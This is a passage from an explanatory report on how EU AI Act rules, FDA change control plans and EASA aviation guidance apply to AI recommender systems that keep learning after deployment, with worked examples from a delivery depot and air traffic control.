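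Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recommender that retrains every month may change little with each update yet rank plans quite differently after two years, and a regulator could argue that its design has changed significantly.

The current text of Article 43, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the developer set them out at the first assessment.

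*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that if anything determines whether human oversight is real before the high-risk rules apply, it will be contracts. For example, a grocery chain could require its software supplier to report waste alongside acceptance and to restore an earlier version within a day. Every firm that uses AI in the EU, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus clarified that firms don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

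### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to approve software that will change. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for medical devices that use AI, describes a plan for future updates that a manufacturer submits along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one. Some other changes still require an application.

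According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The article describes an earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024.

A depot has no duty to write a plan like this, but the format would suit it. The plan could let training change only the value of usual areas, and only between zero and two late hours. It would name the frozen mornings and the pass mark. Under impact, it would note that a higher value could delay deliveries to the outlying villages, and specify how the depot will check for such delays. If training pushes the value to 2.5, the update stops until the owner approves a new plan. The limits should refer to the version the owner first approved, not the latest one.

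### Learning in air traffic control

EU law treats aviation separately. The Omnibus notes that the European Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, while respecting the sector's existing approval system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out the details. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on an earlier concept paper about machine learning.

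That concept paper from EASA covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work jointly with them (Level 2), which would include a tool that advises controllers how to separate two aircraft. It covers models that developers train and then freeze for approval, and excludes learning in operation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's first formal proposal also addresses Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

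Developers can freeze the model in use and still have the recommender learn from controllers, by collecting acceptances and rejections, training a new version offline and submitting it for approval. A controller's rejection then can't change the advice a colleague gets the next day, and there is time to find out whether the rejected advice was wrong. But freezing doesn't remove exposure bias from the log or stop controllers from growing used to the advice, so each new version still needs a test that doesn't rely on their agreement.
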